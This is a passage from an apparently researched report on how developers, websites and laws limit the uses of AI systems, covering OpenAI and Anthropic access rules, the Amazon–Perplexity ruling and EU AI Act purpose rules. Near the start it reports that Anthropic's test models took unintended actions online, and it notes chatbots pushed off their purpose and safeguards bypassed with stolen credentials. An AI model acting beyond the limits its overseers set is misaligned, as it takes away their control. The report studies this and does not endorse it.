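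Internal tests often give models unusual tasks, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often a shop's assistant would do something similar. But they suggest that a developer's control over a setting does not necessarily make it narrow. Anthropic could change the model, the tools and the network connection, and its models still reached places where it did not want them to act.

### Which limits held

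The cases involve limits of different kinds, and different people were in a position to change them:

| Case | Limit | Kind of limit | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's chatbot | Discuss cars | Mostly the stated purpose, at first | Fullpath | Visitors got code; Fullpath tightened it within about a day |
| Kumma | Suit children | OpenAI's rules and FoloToy's safeguards | OpenAI and FoloToy | Failed in tests; FoloToy changed the toy |
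| Autopilot | Use only suitable roads | Written warning | Tesla | Drivers ignored it |
| Autopilot | Keep a person attentive | Technical check | Tesla | Drivers passed the check without watching the road |
| BlueCruise | Hands-free only on Blue Zones | Technical block | Ford | Held in both crashes, which happened on approved roads |
| Cybercab | Passengers cannot drive | Physical, with no manual controls | Tesla | Passengers can't bypass it; Tesla plans to expand the service |
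| Anthropic's tests | Take only intended actions online | Restrictions on an open connection | Anthropic | Models took unintended actions; Anthropic cut off access |

The written limits relied on users to comply, and those users had something to gain by ignoring them. A driver who used Autopilot on an unsuitable road had an easier journey, and a visitor who got a dealer's chatbot to write code had a joke to share. Ford's map restriction and the Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel apply regardless of what the user wants.

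Technical limits worked only for conditions the software could measure directly. Ford's software could reliably detect whether a car was on an approved highway. Attention is harder to measure, so Tesla and Ford instead monitored pressure on the wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze, and inattentive drivers could pass both checks.

Companies' willingness to narrow the setting mattered more than their control over it. Tesla wrote Autopilot's software and could have restricted it to suitable roads, but it rejected the idea for years. OpenAI could have cut off FoloToy at any time, and it did so once FoloToy's bear had become a public embarrassment. Both companies acted only after a regulator or a consumer group had documented the problem.

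This comparison is biased because most of these cases became known only after something went wrong. A written warning that millions of people obey doesn't make the news, and neither does a technical block that fails without causing harm. The products also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much safer a physical limit is than a written one. Still, the pattern has a simple and plausible explanation, which is that people can ignore a warning but can't use a control that the product doesn't have.

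The shop's 50-euro cap on refunds resembles Ford's map, and an instruction to discuss only orders is closer to Tesla's warning. But even with the cap, the assistant could send 40 euros to the wrong customer, just as a car using BlueCruise can hit a stopped vehicle on an approved highway.

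## How developers have enforced limits on access and use

Most case reports begin after a limit has failed. Rule changes provide a different kind of evidence because they have dates, so a researcher with the right records could compare what people did before and after. Economists call such a change a natural experiment if it affects some people but not similar people, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Rule changes at AI companies are poor natural experiments because the companies choose the timing, often change several things at once, and seldom publish the records. They still show what a company was able to enforce and how long it wanted to enforce it.

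### OpenAI's review of each application

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, it reviewed what each business planned to build. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) starts in February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. Two weeks later, it added detailed case-by-case requirements. A shop that wanted an assistant to handle returns would have had to submit it and wait for approval.

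OpenAI dropped its pre-launch review in two steps. From 25 October 2022, a business still had to submit its application but could launch without waiting, as long as it complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. Three weeks later, it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

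In the log, OpenAI mentions a move to an "outcomes-based approach" but doesn't explain why it ended registration. A likely reason is that applications were growing faster than the staff who reviewed them.

A reviewer knows what the product is for but sees it only once, and so would miss a refund tool that the shop adds a month later. Monitoring continues after launch, but without registration the developer no longer has a statement of purpose to compare the traffic with. OpenAI can still look for uses that it forbids to everyone, but the shop's assistant would break none of those rules if it went from handling returns to writing Python scripts and then horoscopes.

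OpenAI still reviews a few uses individually. Customers need its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and it can grant partners exceptions to some of its other bans. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so it resembles a narrow deployment environment set by contract.

The policies also limit autonomy. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded the version in force in July, which banned automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since November bans automating high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions. This wording suits agents better, but OpenAI sees only the tool call, not whether an employee checked it, so an operator could break the rule for a long time before OpenAI found out.

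### Rule-breaking in the GPT Store

Some outside evidence on OpenAI's enforcement after 2022 comes from the GPT Store, where people publish GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. For *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), researchers read through 1,000 GPTs selected to represent a broad range of functions and found that eight (0.8 per cent) offered services that violated OpenAI's policies. One, called Slot Machine Scout, provided gambling services, and another, Anti-Communist GPT, dealt with a forbidden political topic.

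The figure is better read as a minimum for those 1,000 GPTs, because a manual search can easily miss one with an innocent description. The 1,000 were not a random sample; if they had been, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.6 per cent. Both examples had names that gave them away, so a simple search of titles would have found them. Perhaps OpenAI was not looking very hard, or did not consider them important.

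OpenAI has also changed its rules since then. It now bans real-money gambling and political campaigning, and it isn't clear that either GPT would break the current rules.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), a larger study, examined the collection of people's data across 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the connections through which GPTs exchange data with outside services. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five items of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected sensitive information such as passwords, although OpenAI explicitly prohibits this. Only 5.8 per cent of the Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. The researchers used a language model to compare the Actions with their privacy policies, so some of these judgements may be wrong.

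OpenAI requires a GPT that uses an outside service to link to a privacy policy, but it does not review what the policy contains, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). The links worked for 92 of the 109 outside domains examined, or 84 per cent, and one of the broken links was an unfilled placeholder. The two studies used different samples, but the gap between 84 per cent and 5.8 per cent is large. Makers of GPTs were far more likely to supply the link, which a program can check for, than the disclosure, which somebody would have to read.

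These studies cover only the period after OpenAI ended its reviews, so they don't show whether rule-breaking increased. They also don't show that reviewing had become unaffordable. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those 119,274 GPTs once would take about 30,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 17 people, which a company of OpenAI's size could pay for. It would be harder to repeat the review every time someone edited a GPT or connected a new service, which is when drift happens.

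### Approval for gateways

OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for gateways, which are customers that give other people direct access to its models. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the requirement took effect on 20 November. Apps such as the shop's are exempt.

OpenAI said it wanted to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models. According to EconoTimes, approved gateways have to apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with concerns, and enforce the rules consistently across their services. This partly makes up for the fact that OpenAI can't tell a gateway's users apart, since the gateway can. But OpenAI is relying on a company that has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from those users.

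The exemption may also be hard to apply in borderline cases. If the shop's software passes every message to the model, and the model answers whatever customers ask, those customers have something close to direct access, even though the product is officially an assistant for returns. To notice this, OpenAI would have to look at how people use the assistant, as it would have had to before the rule.

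The rule had been in force for about two weeks by early December, too short a time to judge its effects. Data on how many gateways OpenAI has refused or cut off, and on whether their users moved to a rival's model, would help.

### Anthropic's limits on outside agents

Anthropic sells Claude mainly through subscriptions, which have a flat monthly price and a usage limit, and through its API, where customers pay for what they use. An agent such as OpenClaw can run day and night, so a subscriber who connects one may use far more than the subscription price covers.

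字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how Anthropic responded. Early in 2026, Anthropic changed a server setting, and OpenClaw and several coding tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In mid-February, it revised its terms so that subscribers could sign in only through Claude Code and Claude.ai. The article is a secondary account and the only source used here for the dates of these two steps, though Anthropic's current terms contain a similar restriction.

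In early April, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw. The Decoder (2026) reported that he gave capacity as the reason. Anthropic described an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure, and 字母榜 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

This removed only the cheapest way to pay, though people called it a ban. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that users could still run Claude in outside agents if they paid through the API or bought extra usage. For some, this meant paying up to 50 times as much as before, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

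A month later, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, each subscription would include a separate monthly credit for agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reported that agent use would be charged against the credit at API prices and that users would lose any unspent credit. Zed, a code editor that can run Claude Code, warned heavy users of a major cost increase, because their agents had previously drawn on the ordinary subscription limits.

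According to 字母榜, Anthropic abandoned the plan on the day it was due to start, two hours after announcing that it had begun. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms the pause and adds that outside apps would continue to draw on subscription limits. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. It said that nothing else would change for subscribers, whose use of the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, still counts towards their ordinary limits.

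Anthropic's current *Legal and compliance* page forbids outside developers from offering Claude.ai sign-in in their own products or routing requests through their users' subscriptions. Subscribers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even if another company hosts it. Anthropic can enforce these rules without notice. A subscriber who wants to connect OpenClaw would struggle to work out exactly what the rules allow.

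It is also unclear whether the April limit made people run agents less. Anthropic could estimate this by comparing subscribers, who faced higher prices, with API customers, who had been paying by use all along. Suppose subscribers' agents ran for ten hours a day in March and four in May, while API customers' agents ran for six and then five. The estimated effect of the limit would be:

(4 − 10) − (5 − 6) = −5 hours a day

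Subtracting the API customers' change removes the effect of anything that both groups experienced, such as a new model or a holiday. The method relies on the two groups otherwise changing by the same amount, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic users switched groups.

### Customers chosen by the government

In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two companies' newest models. Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners the administration had approved. Officials worried that the strongest models could help hackers find and exploit software flaws. An executive order from the same month allows the government to take up to 30 days to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks.

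OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It expected a broader release within weeks.

Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered that foreign nationals not use Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline for all users days after unveiling them. Anthropic may have been unable to quickly establish its customers' nationality, in which case it could be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out. By November, AWS was offering Fable 5 to its business customers, so this restriction did not last either.

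Anthropic also restricts customers by region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that from 12 November, Anthropic's policy would explicitly cover companies that are headquartered in an unsupported region, or that people there control or mostly own. Anthropic called this a clarification. Company records make ownership easier to check than a person's nationality, but a buyer can still conceal its identity by using a gateway or a front company.

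Vetting customers is one of the use controls that Shevlane proposed, and the June episode shows that it can work quickly when a government insists. But vetting controls only who uses a model. An approved partner could connect GPT-5.6 Sol to its email and bank account and run it in a loop all night without losing the government's approval.

### What a cost limit shows about safety limits

The April limit on outside agents was unusually easy to enforce. Anthropic could define exactly what it forbade, detect at least some of the forbidden traffic, and refuse it at its own servers. Each refusal also saved the company money. The episode is therefore good evidence that a host can shut out a whole class of software when it wants to.

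Anthropic's limits on subscription sign-ins are weaker evidence that a host would enforce limits for safety. Software can recognise a subscription sign-in, but whether an agent is doing something dangerous often depends on files and tools that Anthropic never sees. The financial incentive also reverses, because a safety limit would turn away paying API customers.

The limit did not make the agents narrower, because someone who switched to an API key kept the same model, tools and loop. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of its own Claude Code, so it was not trying to reduce autonomy in general.

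A higher price shortens the time an agent can run. By 字母榜's rough estimate, a medium-sized programming task cost $1 to $2 on one of Anthropic's mid-priced models. An agent that finished one every 15 minutes would have used up the planned $20 credit in two and a half to five hours, so it would have stopped before morning unless its owner paid more. The price would deter a hobbyist, but a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay it.

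Other recent rules also restrict something besides the product's purpose:

| Rule | Main aim | What it restricts | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's application review, until 2022 | Screen out disallowed uses | Each product's purpose | Launch once OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's April limit | Relieve strain on capacity | Subscriptions in outside agents | Run the same agents at API prices |
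| US vetting of GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Who gets early access | Use older models or wait |
| OpenAI's gateway approval | Consistent safeguards | Who can pass on direct access | Build a model into an app without approval |

Of the four, only the application review covered the purpose of every product, and OpenAI dropped it as its business grew. The newer rules cover facts that are easier to check, such as how a customer pays or whether a company resells access. A developer could enforce all the newer rules perfectly while the shop's assistant did things far outside its purpose.

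Customers can also oppose limits. 字母榜 attributes Anthropic's reversal to a fierce reaction from developers, who might react the same way to a safety limit that stopped their agents from working.

### Licences on open weights

A developer that releases open weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has no server at which to refuse a request. To stop a forbidden use, it has to:

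1. find out about the use, although the model may be running on a private computer that sends it no records;
2. show that the product contains its model, which the user may have renamed or retrained;
3. identify the user and find a court with authority over them;
4. persuade the court that the licence binds the user and forbids this use;
5. make sure the user obeys the ruling.

If the developer had an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each step, it would complete all of them about once in 32 attempts. The real odds depend on the user. A large company that advertises the model's name is easy to find and has money to lose, while an anonymous person with a copy may be someone the developer can never reach. Few software companies could make a foreign army comply, which is another difficulty raised by the alleged military use of Meta's models.

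A court ruling binds only the parties to the case, even if the developer wins completely. Other people keep their copies, and the developer usually has no financial reason to pursue them because they would not have paid for the model anyway.

Licence terms about visible facts are easier to enforce than terms about what a model is used for. Anyone can check whether a product displays a required notice, but finding out whether a hospital uses a model for diagnosis or only to write letters may require access to the hospital's records.

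Companies can install Claude Code on their own machines but may not modify it. Anthropic has little chance of inspecting every copy. However, Claude Code is of little use without a Claude model, which in most cases runs on servers that Anthropic or a large cloud company controls, so a company that breaks the licence can lose access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off someone who breaks its licence, because that person already has a copy of the model.

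Hosted models have a similar weakness once their outputs leave the host. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train competing models, and warns that such training can transfer abilities without the safeguards. If a customer trains a model this way anyway and releases its weights, OpenAI can close the customer's account but can't recall the new model.

### Websites that block agents

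An agent that shops or reads online depends on other people's websites. The owners of those sites can limit what it can do by refusing it access, even though they did not build it and have no contract with its developer.

In 2026, several companies limited how AI systems could access websites and data. According to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, Amazon required AI agents to identify themselves and on 20 September blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Reddit ended anonymous access to one of its data feeds in May, which broke a tool that connected Claude to the site. Since 15 September, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has by default blocked mixed-purpose AI crawlers from websites newly added to its service.

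Amazon had already sued Perplexity to keep out an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can browse and buy things in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

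On 9 March, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from letting its assistant access Amazon's store. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the appeals court's decision the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

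The decision depended on how the assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers.

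The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act, and they sent the case back to the lower court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A court might rule differently on an agent that runs in a company's own data centre and contacts Amazon from there, since it lacks the feature that the judges relied on. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (EcomCrew, *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*).

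Under that reasoning, Amazon does not have to serve agents, and it blocked Muse after the ruling. Technical blocks can be difficult to enforce because an agent working through a person's browser can look much like the person. Requiring agents to identify themselves helps only if their developers cooperate.

Websites also block agents for their own purposes. Reddit sells access to its data, and Cloudflare offers site owners a way to charge crawlers, so an agent whose developer pays may get access regardless of how autonomous it is. An agent blocked by one site can still operate on others.

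For the shop, the ruling matters most if its customers send agents to its website. The woman who ran a script through its chat window used her own signed-in account and laptop, so by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she accessed the shop's computers and the developer of her agent software did not. The shop would do better to limit how many messages each account can send than to sue a customer over a few dollars' worth of messages.

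## What the law requires when a system leaves its intended purpose

A company can drop its own rules, as OpenAI did with its reviews of applications, but it has to follow the law. The EU's AI Act ties many duties to a system's purpose, so it is directly relevant to whether the system stays in the setting its makers planned. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. A company can be both a provider and a deployer.

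### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say this purpose can be found in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants can expect some customers to try using it to assess employees who want a promotion.

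Both concepts matter most for high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems with a listed purpose in one of eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Their providers have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

If a shop's AI assistant for questions about returns starts writing Python scripts and horoscopes, it has left its intended purpose. The Act's high-risk rules still don't apply, because none of these uses is on the high-risk list. The Act therefore does little to keep a harmless assistant narrow, and its requirements become demanding only when a system moves into a listed use.

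### When the rules apply

An amendment of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the EU's high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations. The first of these standards appeared only in October, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

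| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; the Commission can enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
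| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A shop that adds a hiring tool in December 2026 has almost a year before the high-risk duties begin, though laws on discrimination and data protection already apply. The Commission's draft describes a transitional rule that exempts systems in service before a cut-off date from the high-risk rules, unless their designs change significantly after that date.

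### The shop screens job applicants

Suppose the shop lets people apply for jobs through its website and gives the assistant a tool that reads each CV, compares it with the job description and returns a ranked shortlist. The model's weights stay the same, but filtering job applications is a listed use, so the assistant will be a high-risk system once the rules apply.

The shop will be responsible for it. If the shop bought the assistant from a software firm, it becomes the provider under the amended rule in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which covers anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop built the assistant on a rented model, it was already the provider, and the new purpose brings heavier duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, reaches the same conclusion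 about a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system. The change of purpose has this effect even if nobody alters the technology.

As provider, the shop will have to:

- manage the tool's risks and check the quality of any data it uses for training or testing;
- write technical documentation and keep logs;
- make sure that a person can oversee the tool;
- show that the tool is accurate and robust enough;
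- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against these requirements, and register the tool in an EU database.

Providers of hiring tools can do the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to inspect the tool first. As deployer, the shop will also have to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

Having an employee make the final choice won't remove these duties. According to Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and human oversight is itself one of the requirements. Splitting the tool into parts probably won't remove the duties either. A module that only does preparatory work can be exempt, but according to Enzai, an AI governance company, it loses the exemption under the draft if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision.

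The firm that first supplied the assistant stops being its provider but must still help the shop by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving it access for testing. The firm has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid this work by forbidding the change, and a shop that ignores the ban will have all of a provider's duties but less of the information it needs to meet them.

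Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to have a written agreement on information and access. It makes no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. It exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, even though a developer of open weights can hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them.

If the shop ignored the rules, several parties might notice, but each would see only part of what was happening:

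| Party | What it could see | What might stop it from acting |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Everything the tool does | The tool saves it work |
| Developer | CVs and rankings, if it keeps logs | It may not review them, and it earns money from the traffic |
| Applicant | A rejection | The shop may never have mentioned the tool |
| National authority | The shop's documents, on request | It has to suspect something first |

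The Commission's AI Office is unlikely to supervise the shop. The Office is mainly responsible for systems whose provider also developed the model, and for those in very large online platforms and search engines, under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A national authority would probably learn of the tool from a complaint, but applicants can't complain if they don't know the shop uses it.

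### Changes after the assessment

A high-risk system that has passed its assessment must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and has it analyse video recordings. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Other cases are harder to classify, such as using the tool for every vacancy, lowering the score an applicant needs, or receiving a new underlying model from the vendor. The answer depends partly on the scope of the first assessment, because a provider can later make the changes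 it foresaw there without another assessment.

A system's behaviour can also change when nobody has altered it. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first program's vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the second program now receives different scores from the ones its maker tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse.

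To describe such changes precisely, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 ways of adapting a trained model. For each, they ask what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model it affects, and what kind of model it is. They stress that the classification doesn't decide whether a change needs reassessment, which depends on the purpose, the risk and the applicable law. Applied to the shop's hiring tool, it can still show what an assessor should look at:

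| Change | How much of the model it affects | Why it may need reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on last year's applications | All of it | Accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| Add a small set of extra weights for warehouse jobs | A removable module | The first assessment may not have covered these jobs |
| Let the model look up attendance records | No weights | It now judges people on new data |
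| Adjust the model's internal activity as it runs | No weights | Its behaviour can change a great deal at almost no cost |
| Stop reviewing rejections by hand | Outside the taxonomy | Human oversight is a legal requirement |

Planned retraining may not need reassessment if the provider described it and its limits in the first assessment. The last row shows that the taxonomy leaves out controls such as output filters and human review. Turning on auto-approve wouldn't change the model's weights, but it might matter more than any other change the shop made. CERRE's own list of relevant changes is broader and includes new tools, agent scaffolds, safeguards and human oversight.

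### Systems without a single purpose

Assessors can compare a hiring tool with the purpose its provider declared, but a general assistant has no such specific purpose to compare it with. CERRE considers a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. HR employees still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

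CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Some of CERRE's members sell general assistants and would benefit from a high threshold, but the concern is reasonable, since a company can't easily carry out a conformity assessment every time an employee thinks of a new use for one. With a high threshold, though, a company could run most of its hiring through a general assistant without any of the safeguards it would need for a specialised tool.

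Agents make the problem worse because one with access to a company's files might start ranking job applicants as a step in a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. CERRE concludes that the rule on changed purposes suits deliberate choices by a company better than purposes that emerge from an agent's own actions.

Lawyers and officials also disagree about who sets the purpose of a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, because the user decides what to do with it. Under the Commission's draft, the purpose depends on the provider's own materials. If these present a system as useful for almost everything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. The draft is closer to the Act's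 definition, which refers to the provider's intention. But it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### What the duties on models add

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these duties apply whatever purpose anyone declares. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a model could pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

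These duties cover risks that no single shop could assess, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. But a developer can meet them without learning whether a particular customer has begun using the model to screen job applicants.

A company that modifies a model can become a model provider too. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, the modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

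Few operators will reach that threshold. It is easy to apply, but it measures how much computing a change uses rather than how much the change affects the model's behaviour. Teaching Toolformer to use tools took less than 1/300 of the threshold's computing, yet greatly improved its results on some benchmarks. A new scaffold needs no training. Afdideh and colleagues cite other researchers who similarly object that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour with negligible computing.

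### Medical software in the United States

US law relies even more on what a maker intends. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this mainly from the maker's claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. Under its rules, the FDA doesn't treat a maker as intending a new use merely because the maker knows that doctors use an approved device that way.

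If the shop advertised an assistant that diagnoses knee pain, the assistant could be a medical device. The shop's ordinary assistant probably isn't one, even if it gives the same answer to a customer who asks about her bad knee while buying running shoes, because the shop never offered a diagnosis.

For the same reason, most general chatbots fall outside device regulation, although many people ask them about their health. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports medical decisions in January 2026, and both still start from a product's intended use. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients about their illnesses. A company that launches a diagnostic chatbot for patients therefore faces more regulation than one whose general chatbot answers the same questions.

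This approach has some justification, because if every health question counted, search engines and word processors might become medical devices, and makers would have to answer for uses they never encouraged. But it also rewards makers for not mentioning uses they know are common. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a provider that markets a system for everything and never mentions hiring may have a high-risk system.

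The FDA also lets the maker of an approved device describe future modifications in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without a new application. An EU provider can similarly foresee changes in its first assessment. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found FDA submissions often omitted technical details needed to judge how reliable a model was and how it had changed.

### Whether terms of use hold up in court

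Where no statute forbids a use, developers rely on their terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these terms may not bind anyone in a US court. Their argument has several steps:

1. A licence normally depends on owning something, usually a copyright.
2. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs, and may not protect its weights, which are arguably just a functional set of numbers.
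3. A developer can instead sue for breach of contract under state law. But some federal courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright leaves free, because federal copyright law overrides it.
4. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a competitor can train on them without having accepted any terms.

Henderson and Lemley also point out that developers had enforced such terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had sought damages or a court order. The licences of many open image generators prohibited making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users did so anyway. The San Francisco city attorney eventually sued some of the websites involved, but the developers did not.

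Courts disagree about the third step, so a developer's chances may depend on where it sues. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. In 2022, another appeals court ruled that the lyrics website Genius could not use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics whose copyright Genius did not own.

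The argument is also weaker for rules about conduct than for rules about copying. A term that forbids a shop from using a hosted model to screen job applicants doesn't restrict copying, and the shop has agreed to it directly. The developer can end the shop's access without going to court, but it has much less power over someone who downloaded open weights from a third party.

Later cases have not settled the matter. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen credentials to get past safeguards on AI models it hosted, and a court let it seize a website they used. Microsoft relied largely on laws against unauthorised access and other wrongdoing, so the case offers little guidance on ordinary terms of use. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity against Amazon supports Henderson and Lemley's doubts about the federal computer-access law, though that case concerned a shopping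 website.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. They accept that weak terms leave developers with fewer ways to prevent harm, but note that strong terms can deter honest research and competition. California has combined legislation with licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that preserves a system's ability to put hidden labels in the content it generates, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed that ability.

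### Evidence that use stayed within its limits

A duty to limit a system's use doesn't prove that anyone limited it. The conformity assessment would record how the shop planned to use the hiring tool, but not how its managers used it six months later. Tesla's recall records similarly show how many cars received the remedy, but not how many drivers paid attention afterwards.

Monitoring after sale comes closer to providing proof. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and deployers must monitor how it runs and report risks. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

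A plan that tracks only accuracy could miss a change of purpose. The tool might rank applicants well while managers also used it to decide whom to dismiss. To detect this, the shop would have to log who ran the tool, on whose records and for which decision. If an auditor checked 300 randomly chosen logged runs and all concerned hiring, the shop could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of logged runs were for anything else. The check would not detect a manager who pasted the same records into a general chatbot.

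The EU's new ban on non-consensual sexual images comes closest to requiring effective limits. It covers systems made to produce such images, and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the Official Journal, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider that only prohibited the images in its terms would probably break the law.

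The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December 2026, so its effect is still unknown. A similar rule for hiring would be harder to write because a request to compare two people's skills could come from a recruiter or a football coach, whereas a classifier can often recognise a forbidden image from the image alone.
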